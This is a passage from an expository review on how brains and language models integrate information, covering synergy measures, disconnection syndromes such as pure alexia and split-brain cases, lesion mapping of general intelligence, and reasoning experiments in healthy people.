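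Measuring pairs can also miss information spread across larger groups. Suppose three coins are tossed and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. The answer depends on all three coins, and the results of any two give no information about it, so a study of pairs would find no synergy. *Multivariate information theory uncovers synergistic subsystems of the human cerebral cortex* (2023) reports synergistic groups of brain regions that an ordinary analysis of pairwise connections does not reveal. Larger groups are hard to examine because the number of ways to divide the information grows extremely fast with group size. Riedl and Rosas put the practical limit for a full decomposition at about five sources.

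Researchers also don't agree on a definition of redundancy. The decomposition has three equations and four unknowns, so they have to add a rule to solve it. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, and some of the properties researchers want from a definition contradict one another. The exclusive-or and the two copies are easy cases because every definition that avoids negative amounts gives the same answer for them.

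A harder case is the AND of two coin flips, which is 1 only if both coins are 1. Each coin alone gives 0.311 bits of information about the result, and both together give 0.811. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show that the redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, depending on the definition, so the synergy ranges from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. Only the difference between the two, 0.189 bits, is the same under every definition.

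One popular rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two sources' information about the target. Among definitions without negative amounts, it gives the highest values for both redundancy and synergy. Suppose the target is a record of two separate coin flips. Each coin gives one bit about the target, and together they give two. The rule counts one bit as redundant, although neither coin reveals anything about the other, and the equations then require the remaining bit to count as synergistic. The measure that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe gives the same answer in this case.

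High synergy in this sense need not mean that two components influence each other. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) tested the popular rule on a simple model of particles moving at random. Synergy fell as the coupling between the particles grew stronger. The paper concludes that synergy under this rule reflects how well the sources complement each other more than how much they interact. The name "synergistic core" may therefore suggest more cooperation between heads than the measurements can establish.

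These language models are all fairly small, as are most of the vision-language models discussed earlier, and the largest models may be organised differently.

### Efficient but fragile

If these measurements do capture integration, they suggest that a system should be most sensitive to how its components are joined where information depends on combining sources. Losing one of two copies of a signal removes no information, because the copies are redundant, but losing either input to an exclusive-or leaves an observer with no information about its output.

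Noise has a similar effect. In the earlier majority-vote example, each of the nine components is right 90% of the time, and their majority vote is right about 99.9% of the time. If each component instead carried a different bit, and the answer depended on whether an odd number of the bits were 1, the answer would be right only about 57% of the time, because each error flips it.

Synergy compensates for this by making better use of a limited number of units. If ten units all copy one bit, an observer can use them to answer only one yes-or-no question. If they carry ten independent bits, the observer can choose any group of units and check whether an odd number of them are on. There are 1,023 such groups, only ten of which are single units. The units still hold only ten bits, but an observer can draw many more distinctions by reading them in groups than by reading them one at a time.

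Changing only the timing between components can show how sensitive a system is to integration. For example, two components might each send a new random bit every second to a third, which reports whether the two bits differ. If one bit arrives a second late, the third component compares bits from different moments, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the level of guessing, even though all three components work as before. If the two had sent copies of the same bit, the third could have used whichever arrived on time, and the delay would have done no harm.

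A similar effect may occur in conversations with language models. Riedl and Rosas cite evidence that models do sharply worse when a user splits instructions across as few as two messages, even though the whole conversation stays in the context window. They conjecture that the model commits itself before it has processed all the instructions together, which would harm only tasks that depend on combining the instructions. They have not tested this. If they are right, a benchmark consisting mostly of tasks with redundant clues would underestimate how much integration matters.

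The noise experiments on attention heads fit this reasoning, but they do not measure integration sensitivity. Adding noise to the heads themselves damages components instead of changing only the connections. A closer test would leave every head intact and delay or distort its output.

### How specialised neurons and a synergistic core can coexist

The studies that found specialised neurons and a synergistic core measured different parts of the network. Han and colleagues studied the neurons that transform each token's list of numbers, while Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues mostly studied the attention heads that move information between tokens. Both findings could hold, with specialised neurons doing the separate calculations and attention heads bringing the results together.

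The specialised neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, though language neurons were also present in early ones. The synergistic heads were in the middle layers. These locations are compatible with a model that keeps its kinds of reasoning apart within a layer and combines their results there or soon afterwards.

Synergy may require specialisation, because combining neurons that all responded in the same way would add nothing. The brain scans suggest a similar division, with redundancy stronger within networks and synergy stronger between them. The modules in language models also overlap considerably, since tasks in different domains shared many more of their top neurons than expected by chance. This resembles Simon's nearly decomposable systems, although links that look weak on single-domain tasks could matter a great deal on tasks that combine domains.

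Researchers could use the detective novel to test for integration in a trained model. They would first find the model's neurons for logic and for social reasoning, and the attention heads that carry information from one group to the other. They would then distort only the information those heads carry. This should do little harm to the model's performance on pure logic problems or simple questions about emotions. But if the model integrates the two abilities through those heads, it should become much worse at naming the murderer.

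## Brain damage and disconnection

A stroke or an operation sometimes cuts the connection between two brain regions but leaves the regions largely intact. Brain regions exchange signals through white matter, bundles of long nerve fibres beneath the brain's surface. In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind argued that damage to these bundles, rather than to the regions they join, explains many puzzling disorders of language, perception and movement, which neurologists call disconnection syndromes.

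### Writing without reading

A person with alexia without agraphia, also called pure alexia, can write a sentence but cannot read it back. The condition is rare, although *Clinicoradiological Features of Alexia Without Agraphia* (Carranza-Rentería and Swerdloff, 2024) describes two patients seen at the same hospital in one week. The French neurologist Jules Dejerine first described the condition in 1892, and Geschwind later took up his explanation.

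The visual cortex in each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite half of a person's view. The language regions are usually in the left hemisphere, so signals from a word on the left have to cross over from the right hemisphere before the person can read it. They cross through the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum, which is the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres.

According to *Alexia Without Agraphia*, most cases begin with a blocked artery, which causes a stroke that damages both the left visual cortex and the splenium. The damage to the visual cortex makes patients blind in the right half of the visual field, and the damage to the splenium stops words seen in the left half from reaching the language regions. Patients see the letters but cannot turn them into words. They can still write because writing does not need this route, and because a different artery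 supplies the angular gyrus, where Dejerine thought the brain stored the visual forms of words.

On this account, a patient loses the ability to read only when both the left visual cortex and the splenium are damaged. Words could still cross to the left hemisphere through the splenium if only the left visual cortex were damaged, and words on the right would still reach the left hemisphere directly if the damage were only to the splenium.

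Neurologists have since revised Dejerine's account, in which the path from the visual cortex to the angular gyrus only carries signals. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* describes a region along that path, the visual word form area, that processes strings of letters. A patient with damage there has lost a component as well as a connection. The syndrome is also less clear-cut than its name suggests. *Cognitive and neuroanatomical assessment of alexia and agraphia in Japanese* notes that some cases do not involve the splenium, and that many patients also have slight trouble with writing.

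Brain surgery provides cleaner evidence that a broken connection alone can cause a deficit. *Converting sounds to meaning with ventral semantic language networks* describes seven patients who had operations on a tract that runs from the visual cortex into the temporal lobe. Cutting the rear of the tract, which leads to the visual word form area, caused pure alexia. Removing the front caused only temporary trouble reading.

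Surgeons can also disrupt white matter briefly with a small electric current, which gives the brain no time to reorganise. In *White matter disconnectivity fingerprints causally linked to dissociated forms of alexia*, stimulation caused pure alexia at seven sites and two other kinds of reading failure at 20 more. Each kind had its own pattern of interrupted connections, though the researchers estimated these from scans of other people's brains. For reading, at least, the effect of a break depends heavily on its exact location. An intact visual system is of little use for reading without the right connection to language, much as a vision-language model can fail to use a good image encoder.

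### Cutting the link between the hemispheres

Surgeons occasionally cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. This operation comes closer than a stroke to changing the brain's connections while leaving its components intact, although years of epilepsy may already have altered these patients' brains.

Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing such "split-brain" patients at Caltech in the 1960s. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives a typical example. A patient with closed eyes can name a comb in the right hand, because signals from that hand go to the left hemisphere, which controls speech. The patient cannot name a comb in the left hand but, when asked to use it, will run it through their hair.

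Other tests require the patient to combine two pieces of information. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient known as JW, who was shown a different word on each side. After seeing "bow" and "arrow", JW drew a bow and arrow with the left hand, which seemed to show that JW had integrated the words. After seeing "hot" and "dog", JW used the same hand to draw a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never drew a hot dog. A person can draw a bow and then an arrow without relating them, but the idea of a hot dog depends on both words together. This makes it a case of synergistic information, and the bow and arrow test could not have revealed its loss.

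*What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, in The MIT Press Reader, reports that patients seem ordinary in daily life and that their IQ does not change after surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the largest connection in the brain. During an ordinary IQ test, however, people move their eyes around the page, so both hemispheres receive much the same material and neither has to rely on the other for it. The unchanged scores are therefore good evidence that each hemisphere keeps working, but they don't show that the connection contributes little to general intelligence. They are only weak evidence about tasks in which each hemisphere holds information the other lacks.

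Separating the brain's hemispheres can even improve performance. Volz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people searched for a target among other shapes. Split-brain patients found the target about twice as fast when the shapes were split evenly between the two sides as when they were all on one side. Healthy people were no faster when the shapes were divided. Apparently, the separated hemispheres searched in parallel and the connected ones did not.

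### How much still gets across

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two split-brain patients with complete cuts. Both could detect a picture anywhere in view and could recognise its location, orientation and identity well above chance, whether they answered in words or with either hand. The result was the same even when they were confident of their answers, which the researchers took as a sign of conscious perception. This contradicts the textbook account, which holds that such patients can respond to a picture on the left only with the left hand, and to one on the right only with the right hand or in words. As expected, neither patient could compare pictures on opposite sides. The researchers concluded that the operation divides visual perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

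Volz and colleagues disagree, and suggest that patients learn cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere influences the other through tiny movements of the eyes or face. In an earlier experiment, a patient known as LB could name any number from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but took steadily longer for larger numbers. LB explained that he counted silently until one number "stood out". Information about location might also cross through connections deep in the brain, which the operation leaves intact, and each hemisphere has some control over both arms.

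Response times could help decide between these explanations, because cueing should take longer than a direct connection. Pinto and colleagues replied that their patient pointed to locations about equally fast in both conditions. Volz and colleagues answered that years of practice could have made cueing fast, and that the 2017 study included no response times for most of the spoken answers.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers on both sides of the debate, concludes that the evidence cannot yet settle whether consciousness divides in split-brain patients. It reports more agreement on what these patients can do. Nearly all can tell whether two dots on opposite sides of the visual field create an impression of movement, and whether two line segments on opposite sides would meet if extended. Most cannot tell whether two shapes on opposite sides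 are the same.

Much of this pattern would follow if only a little information could cross. Choosing between two numbers takes one bit and choosing among eight takes three, so LB's silent counting was enough. Identifying an arbitrary picture takes far more information. A test with few possible answers can therefore make a very limited connection look like a good one.

Few split-brain patients are available to study, and the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) quotes Pinto saying they are "rapidly decreasing in numbers". They also differ in which smaller connections their surgeons cut and in how much language their right hemispheres support, so two research groups that each study two or three patients can reach opposite conclusions.

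### One centimetre of fibres

A partial cut gives a better idea than a complete one of how exact the brain's wiring has to be. Santander, Bekir and colleagues compared the two in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025). According to Petrova's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication* (2025), four of the six patients had complete cuts, one had about 62% of the corpus callosum left, and another, known as BT, had about 10%. BT's surgeon had intended to cut all of it but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, which left about a centimetre of the splenium.

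The researchers scanned the patients at rest and measured how closely activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together. This synchrony was much weaker in patients with complete cuts than in 100 healthy people, but nearly normal in both patients with partial cuts.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, report simple tests of BT and three patients with complete cuts. Fibres in different parts of the corpus callosum were thought to carry different kinds of information, with the splenium responsible for vision. Bekir and colleagues therefore expected BT to combine visual information but to fail the other tests. These are the numbers of correct answers:

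| Test | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a touch, same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Show the same place on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
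| Count fingers seen on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Count fingers seen on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |

TJ's results for touch are the clearest evidence of a broken connection. She said she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, but her scores for that hand rule out numbness. She also struggled to copy patterns of coloured blocks with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, then copied five of six correctly with her left.

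Some of the other results are weaker. NR named three objects held in the left hand and BT named four, but the researchers counted three as chance and four as success. A difference of one object is too small to show that BT's hemispheres communicate and NR's do not.

BT also had more time to recover. He was tested about six years after his operation, compared with six to 34 months for the other three. Time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since earlier patients with complete cuts still failed to compare shapes many years after surgery. But time may have helped BT use his remaining fibres. Some earlier patients who also kept only the splenium showed selective failures when tested two to six months after surgery. Fernandez reports signs of unusual routes in BT's brain, running from the front to the back and possibly crossing there. But nobody tested BT soon after his operation,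 so he may never have had symptoms.

A tenth of the corpus callosum is still a large connection. BT would have 20 to 25 million of the estimated 200 to 250 million fibres if they were evenly spread. Counting up to five fingers requires little more than two bits. BT might do worse on tasks that require the hemispheres to exchange a lot of information quickly, which these tests did not measure.

Within that limit, the results suggest a threshold. Keeping a tenth of the fibres instead of none seems to have prevented disconnection and allowed normal performance, and the patient with 62% did no better on such tests.

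Which fibres of the corpus callosum survive may matter more than how many. In pure alexia, patients cannot read after a stroke that can damage the splenium while sparing most of the corpus callosum. BT, who lost most of the corpus callosum but kept part of the splenium, passed every test. The comparison is imperfect because the stroke also damages the left visual cortex. Researchers do not yet know whether someone who kept only the front of the corpus callosum could adapt as well as BT.

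The scans should be interpreted more cautiously than the behaviour. Some networks for sensation and movement stayed synchronised between the hemispheres even in patients with complete cuts who failed the tests. In *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026) had eight patients watch films, and synchrony between the hemispheres increased across much of the brain. Both hemispheres received the same film, so their activity could match without any exchange of information.

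Electrical recordings are even harder to interpret. Skinner, Volz and colleagues (2026) found in *Interhemispheric EEG connectivity before and after callosotomy* that activity was more similar within hemispheres than between them in all but one recording. The exception came from a patient 57 days after the corpus callosum was completely cut, when the difference should have been largest.

### Living with one hemisphere

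Some people function well after losing a hemisphere. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned adults who had had a hemisphere removed in childhood to treat epilepsy. Within each brain network, the remaining regions worked together much as they do in healthy people, but activity in different networks was more closely linked than usual. The loss affects even networks that normally span both hemispheres. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues point out in *Reorganization of the Social Brain* (2021) that the networks for social reasoning, for example, include matching regions on both sides.

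An adult can sometimes adapt too. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a man who lost the use of most of one hemisphere as an adult, after a massive stroke. Six years later he was functioning well. All seven networks the researchers examined in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly linked to one another than in 20 healthy people. The stronger links may have helped him recover or may be a side effect of the injury. His recovery was unusually good, and a single case can't show how likely such a recovery is.

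In a hemispherotomy, surgeons leave a hemisphere in place but cut its connections to the rest of the brain. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients who had this operation. Regions in the isolated hemisphere still formed recognisable networks, but their activity no longer matched that of the other side. Blood flow in the isolated hemispheres was 37% and 76% of the healthy average. A hemisphere can therefore keep much of its internal organisation while contributing nothing to the person's behaviour.

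These cases suggest that general intelligence does not need one exact pattern of connections. A brain with one hemisphere has lost about half its components and all the links between the two sides, but it can still support a wide range of abilities. However, the brain keeps learning after the damage, so its components change along with their connections, as they do in joint training.

### Simple tasks that patients cannot organise

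Damage can also spare individual abilities but disrupt their coordination. In 1991 the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described patients with frontal lobe damage who did well on intelligence tests and on most standard tests of frontal function. Shallice and Burgess sent them to a shopping street with a list of easy errands, such as buying a loaf of bread, and a few rules to follow. The patients broke rules, worked inefficiently and left errands undone. On another test, which required dividing a fixed time among several simple tasks, they tended to spend too long on some and never start others.

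Each errand was easy, but the patients had to keep several aims in mind, decide when to switch and notice when a rule applied. A standard test removes most of this work because the examiner presents one problem at a time and says when to stop. A person can therefore score well on many separate tests and still have trouble running a household.

In 1999, James Waltz and colleagues found a similar failure within single problems. Suppose a person has to put Ann, Beth and Carol in order of height, and reads that Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol. The statements already follow the order, so the person can deal with them one at a time. If the same two statements are swapped, the person has to consider them together to place Ann. Patients with prefrontal damage did well on the first kind of problem and very badly on the second. Patients with damage to the front of the temporal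 lobes could solve both kinds, although they had more trouble with memory and knowledge.

The contrast between the two groups makes it unlikely that the second kind of problem was simply harder for anyone with brain damage. But Waltz's patients had a form of dementia, which spreads gradually across the borders between brain regions.

Both studies also leave open what the patients had lost. Their other abilities may have survived while the connections between those abilities failed, or they may have lost a component that combines and schedules the work of the others. Researchers cannot tell which from the symptoms alone, so they also need to know where the damage is.

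### Mapping g in damaged brains

Researchers compare many patients at once to find out which damage lowers g. Barbey, Colom and colleagues (2012), in *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function*, studied 182 American veterans with penetrating head injuries from the Vietnam War. They calculated each man's g from his scores on a standard intelligence test. They divided the brain into small cubes and, for each cube, compared g between men with and without damage there. They left out cubes where fewer than four men had damage.

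Lower g was associated with damage to parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, mostly on the left, and to the white matter between them. Much of the effect was concentrated in the core of the white matter. Barbey and colleagues concluded that g reflects how well the brain combines verbal, spatial, motor and executive processes through a limited set of connections. In 2010, Gläscher and colleagues had found a similar left-sided network that also involved white matter.

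Executive function, the ability to plan and control one's own behaviour, had almost the same map as g, and the two scores correlated at 0.87. By contrast, Shallice and Burgess's patients had high intelligence scores but poor control of their behaviour. The tests may explain the difference, since the veterans' executive tests were short, structured tasks, such as sorting cards or listing words, and did not require anyone to organise an afternoon of errands.

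In *Cognition disconnected*, Sozer, Griffis and colleagues (2026) examined connections more directly in 473 patients. They used a map of fibres in healthy people to estimate the share of fibres between each pair of 245 regions that a patient's injury had cut. Lower g was associated with widespread disconnections in the left hemisphere, especially between the prefrontal and temporal regions and between the temporal and parietal regions. It was also associated with disconnections between the two hemispheres.

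These estimates come from the same injuries as the ordinary lesion map, so they are not independent evidence that connections matter more than regions. It is also unclear why the left side is so prominent. Language might explain it, since patients need language to understand most tests. But about half the tests relied on visual material, and language had a partly different map once the researchers separated it from g.

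Separating g from specific abilities also showed that two patients can score poorly on the same tests for different reasons. Sozer and colleagues describe two people with low visual and spatial scores. One had damage on the right side of the brain and average g. The other had damage on the left side and low g, which accounted for the poor visual scores. Researchers who ignored g when mapping the injuries would have classed both as damage to the visual system.

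Injuries do not follow the borders of brain regions, which is a problem for all such maps. Suppose a test depends on a tract of white matter and not at all on the cortex beside it, and damage to the tract lowers a patient's score from 100 to 85. Among 100 patients, 20 have damage to the tract and 20 have damage to the cortex, including 16 who have both. Patients with damaged cortex will average 88 and the others 99.25, a gap of more than 11 points, although the cortex contributes nothing to the score. The same error can also make a tract look important when the test depends only on the cortex.

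### Linking regions or specific regions

One way to reduce this problem is to choose patients by the role of the damaged region. In 2014 David Warren and colleagues compared two groups of patients. The first had damage where several brain networks meet, in regions that probably helped to link them. The second had damage in regions with many connections, mostly within one network. The first group had trouble with a wider range of abilities, including some that damage to a single network would not explain. Which networks a region joined was therefore a better guide to the harm than how many connections it had.

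Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues think a patient's reasoning suffers because of damage to a particular set of regions, the multiple-demand network, and that the general quality of the brain's connections matters less. In 2010 they reported that the more damage patients had to this network, the more they lost of their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Damage elsewhere mattered much less. A 2018 study found that damage to the language network predicted trouble with producing words but not a loss of fluid intelligence.

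The two explanations overlap. Duncan has argued that the multiple-demand network assembles the parts of a task, so its regions may matter because they integrate those parts. The studies also measured different things, since Barbey and colleagues' version of g includes vocabulary and general knowledge, which depend on language, while fluid intelligence does not draw on them in the same way. The multiple-demand and language networks also lie so close together that, as Sozer and colleagues warn, even a small injury can damage both.

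Patients with intact multiple-demand regions but severed fibres between them would provide the best test. If they reasoned normally, the regions themselves would matter most, but if they reasoned as badly as people who had lost the regions, the connections would be essential too. Such patients are hard to find because few injuries stay within the white matter.

Lesions can show that a region or tract is necessary, which scans of healthy people cannot do. But they reveal only the losses that remain when patients are tested. The veterans took their tests some three decades after their injuries, and half of Sozer and colleagues' patients took theirs more than a year after injury. Some regions could therefore be missing from the maps because other regions had taken over their functions. But recovery does not seem to explain the maps as a whole. Sozer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which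 a map based on long-standing injuries predicted g from the location of the damage alone in patients with recent injuries.

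## Reasoning experiments and brain imaging in healthy people

A brain injury usually damages both components and the connections between them. In healthy people, psychologists can instead change the task so that the same abilities have to work together in a different way.

### Splitting a reasoning problem into parts

Tests of fluid intelligence often use matrix problems, in which a person works out the missing figure in a grid. In *Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (2017), John Duncan and colleagues at the University of Cambridge changed the layout of such problems. Each grid had four cells, one of them empty, and each figure had three features attached to a central shape. This invented item works in the same way:

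| Position of the feature | Top left cell | Top right cell | Bottom left cell | Bottom right cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | circle | circle | square | ? |
| Top | short line | long line | short line | ? |
| Right | arrow up | arrow up | arrow down | ? |

In the top row, the circle stays a circle, the short line becomes long, and the arrow keeps its direction. The bottom row must change in the same way, so the missing figure has a square, a long line and an arrow pointing down.

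In the combined version of the test, people saw three complete figures and drew the fourth. In the separated version, each feature had its own small grid, like the rows of the table. People drew their answers in both versions, so they could draw one feature at a time without holding a whole figure in mind.

Adults with low fluid intelligence did poorly on the combined version, but most of their errors disappeared when the features were separate. They evidently had the abilities needed for each step. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017), a summary from Duncan's institute, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, suggests that fluid intelligence tests mainly measure "cognitive segmentation", the ability to divide a problem into parts and attend to each separately.

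*Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* (O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10. The children drew 56% of the features correctly in the combined version and 89% in the separated one. Each feature had two possible forms, so a child choosing at random would get half of them right. If errors on the three features were independent, the children would have drawn about 18% of whole figures correctly in the combined version and 70% in the separated one.

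Unlike low-scoring adults, children with low fluid intelligence gained no more from the separated layout than their peers did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that most children of this age have trouble dividing problems into parts, as low-scoring adults do. Doing the separated version first did not help the children with the combined one, so practice on divided problems did not teach them to divide later ones. The instructions for both versions had already told them to work on one feature at a time, which may have left little more to learn.

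This comes close to a test of integration sensitivity in people, because each person brings the same abilities to both layouts. But people did better when the information was separated than when it was combined. The combined version required them to focus on one feature and ignore the other two, which depends on routing and control. Dividing the problem was also safe because the features are independent. By contrast, the language-model pipelines described earlier lost accuracy when they divided mathematics problems, since later stages could lack information from the original problem.

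The experiment does not show whether low scorers have a weak component for dividing problems or weak links between components that work well. The two layouts may also place different demands on working memory, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

### Rules that people can state but do not follow

People sometimes understand a rule, remember it and still fail to act on it, which psychologists call goal neglect. It is common after frontal lobe damage, but healthy people do it too. *Binet's Error* describes a test in which pairs of letters and digits appear in quick succession. People have to read out only the letters on one side and switch sides when a cue appears.

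Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each. Before each task, the researchers questioned people about the rules until they answered every question correctly. Pictures then appeared for two seconds each, and the person had to press the right key for each one. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if the person responded correctly less than a quarter of the time when it applied.

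By this standard, people neglected 28% of the rules. In 65% of these cases, they could still state the rule correctly at the end of the task.

Scores on the rule tasks correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.57. The correlations for four ordinary memory tests ranged from 0.35, for remembering words while checking sums, to 0.45, for repeating a sequence of locations. The rule tasks predicted fluid intelligence significantly better than three of these tests did, but not significantly better than the location test. Leaving out the rules that people had forgotten did not change the correlation, so forgetting does not explain it.

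Having more rules makes neglect worse, even when the extra rules do not apply at the time. In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, people followed one rule at a time from a set of either two or four. With four, they missed more targets, and activity in the multiple-demand network was weaker. However, Bhandari and Duncan report in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* that when a task divides into separate parts, neglect depends on how complex each part is, not on the total number of rules.

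Duncan and colleagues propose that people turn instructions into a mental program that brings in each rule when it applies, and that fluid intelligence reflects how well they build such programs. On this account, a neglected rule is like the answer that a probe can find inside a vision-language model but that never affects the model's output. But people had plenty of time to recall the rules and only about two seconds to apply them, so some may have remembered the right rule too late to use it, which would be a failure of timing more than of control.

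### Combining the shape of a room with the colour of a wall

People can also notice two facts and fail to combine them. Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson studied this in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (1999), using a small rectangular room with identical panels in its four corners. A student watched an experimenter hide some keys behind one of the panels, turned around with eyes closed until disoriented, and then pointed to where they thought the keys were.

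Suppose the keys are in a corner of a rectangular room, with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right. If all the walls are white, the diagonally opposite corner looks the same, so the shape of the room leaves two possible corners. If only the short wall beside the keys is blue, colour alone also leaves two corners, one at each end of that wall, but shape and colour together leave only one.

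In earlier experiments, rats and young children searched the two corners with the right shape about equally often, even when a colour or marking distinguished the correct one. Adults normally have no such trouble, but 16 students also searched both corners about equally often when they had to repeat a recorded newspaper article aloud as they listened to it.

Twelve of the 16 students in one experiment said they had noticed the blue wall by their first search, and several said they had tried to use it but could not, so they had not simply missed the colour. In another experiment, the researchers hid a sticker directly behind the blue or the white wall, so colour alone was enough to find it. Students who were repeating speech usually chose the correct wall.

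Other students clapped along to a changing rhythm instead of repeating speech, and they mostly found the right corner. The researchers concluded that people use language to combine the two clues. A phrase such as "left of the blue wall" puts a direction and a colour into one format. Children start to succeed at about six, when many begin using "left" and "right" to describe the room. The researchers had also found that clapping was at least as distracting as repeating speech during a visual search, but that test had only five people in each group and could easily have missed a difference.

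Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, found a weaker effect. They noted that the original students knew only that they would see something happen and should try to notice it. When 19 new students got the same vague instructions, repeating speech made them worse at using the blue wall, but they still used it more than chance would predict. Repeating speech made no significant difference for another 19 students, who got a clear explanation and one practice attempt.

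Ratliff and Newcombe also had 16 students picture a block letter and classify its corners while searching for the keys. These students only had to say "yes" or "no", but they did worse than those repeating speech. This suggests that people combine the clues at least partly through spatial thinking, which repeating speech may also disturb.

Chickens, pigeons, fish and monkeys can combine the shape of an enclosure with a landmark, so language cannot be necessary for this in every animal, though some of these animals had extensive training. Shusterman, Lee and Spelke (2011) note that children use landmarks much more readily in a room with four times the area, and that room size also affects adults who are repeating speech.

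The claim that language combines the information therefore looks doubtful, but the original observation still matters. Students could use the shape of the room and remember the colour of a wall, yet fail to put the two together. A clearer explanation and one practice attempt prevented most of these failures. At least in this narrow task, a modest change in conditions can determine whether people integrate information they already have.

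### Two theories of intelligence and brain networks

Behavioural experiments can show that people fail to organise or combine information, but not which brain connections are involved. Researchers therefore look for features of the brain that vary with g. Two theories predict different findings.

Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory in 2007 after reviewing 37 imaging studies. In their account, regions towards the back and sides of the brain process what a person sees and hears, parietal regions relate the pieces to each other, and frontal regions test possible solutions. White matter carries information between these regions. The theory predicts that g depends mainly on these regions and the connections among them.

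Aron Barbey's network neuroscience theory, published in 2018, places more weight on the organisation of the whole brain. Barbey argued that familiar knowledge relies on patterns of brain activity that are easy to reach through strong connections, while new problems require patterns that are harder to reach and depend more on weak connections. On this view, g reflects how flexibly the brain can move between such patterns, so measures of the whole network and how it changes should predict g better than the condition of any fixed set of regions.

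One simple idea about the whole network is that people reason better if information has a shorter route between regions. Researchers measure this as global efficiency:

efficiency = average of 1 / d(i, j) over all pairs of regions

Here d(i, j) is the length of the shortest route between regions i and j. Suppose four regions form a chain, with each link counting as one step. Three pairs are one step apart, two pairs are two steps apart, and one pair is three steps apart, so the efficiency is about 0.72. Connecting the two ends turns the chain into a ring and raises the efficiency to about 0.83.

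In 2018 Johann Kruschwitz and colleagues tested this idea in 1,096 people from the Human Connectome Project, a collection of brain scans and test scores. They measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together while participants rested, and calculated each person's global efficiency from these links. Global efficiency was not associated with general, fluid or crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge).

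This is strong evidence against a simple link between g and the efficiency of the resting brain. It is weaker evidence against Barbey's theory, because one average for a whole scan does not measure how easily the brain changes from one pattern to another. Also, two networks can have the same efficiency but connect different regions.

### Small effects spread across the brain

The largest recent study, *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026), examined the brain's physical wiring. It used scans of 38,824 people aged 26 to 84, nearly all from UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. The researchers divided each brain into 85 regions and estimated the strength of 818 connections between them in three ways.

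The researchers combined results from about half of the UK Biobank participants and two smaller groups to estimate how each connection related to g. They then used these estimates to predict g in the remaining UK Biobank participants, whose data they had held back.

| Measure of each connection | What it indicates | Correlation with g in the held-back group |
|---|---|---|
| Streamline count | Estimated number of fibre paths | about 0.26 |
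| Fractional anisotropy | How consistently water moves in one direction, which suggests orderly fibres | about 0.13 |
| Mean diffusivity | How freely water moves, where less movement suggests healthier fibres | about 0.18 |

A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the differences in g between people, and one of 0.13 for less than 2%. The short touchscreen tests in UK Biobank measured g imprecisely, so the true correlations are probably somewhat stronger.

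Brain size explains much of the best result. Larger brains had more estimated fibre paths, with a correlation of 0.80. Earlier research had found a correlation of about 0.3 between g and brain volume alone, so a map of 818 connections correlated with g no more strongly than a single measurement of size. When Buchanan and colleagues adjusted the fibre counts for the size of each region, the average link between g and a region's local network fell from 0.10 to 0.03. They suggest that larger brains may support higher g partly because they contain more connections, but these data cannot separate the effect of extra connections from that of extra tissue.

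The other two measures depend very little on brain size, so they are better evidence that the quality of connections matters. But most of the participants were middle-aged or older, and the link between mean diffusivity and g became stronger with age. So part of the pattern may reflect how well people's brains have aged rather than how connections support reasoning in healthy young adults. Illness also contributes, since leaving out people with conditions such as stroke or dementia weakened the links by up to 7% in UK Biobank and up to 28% in a group of 73-year-olds.

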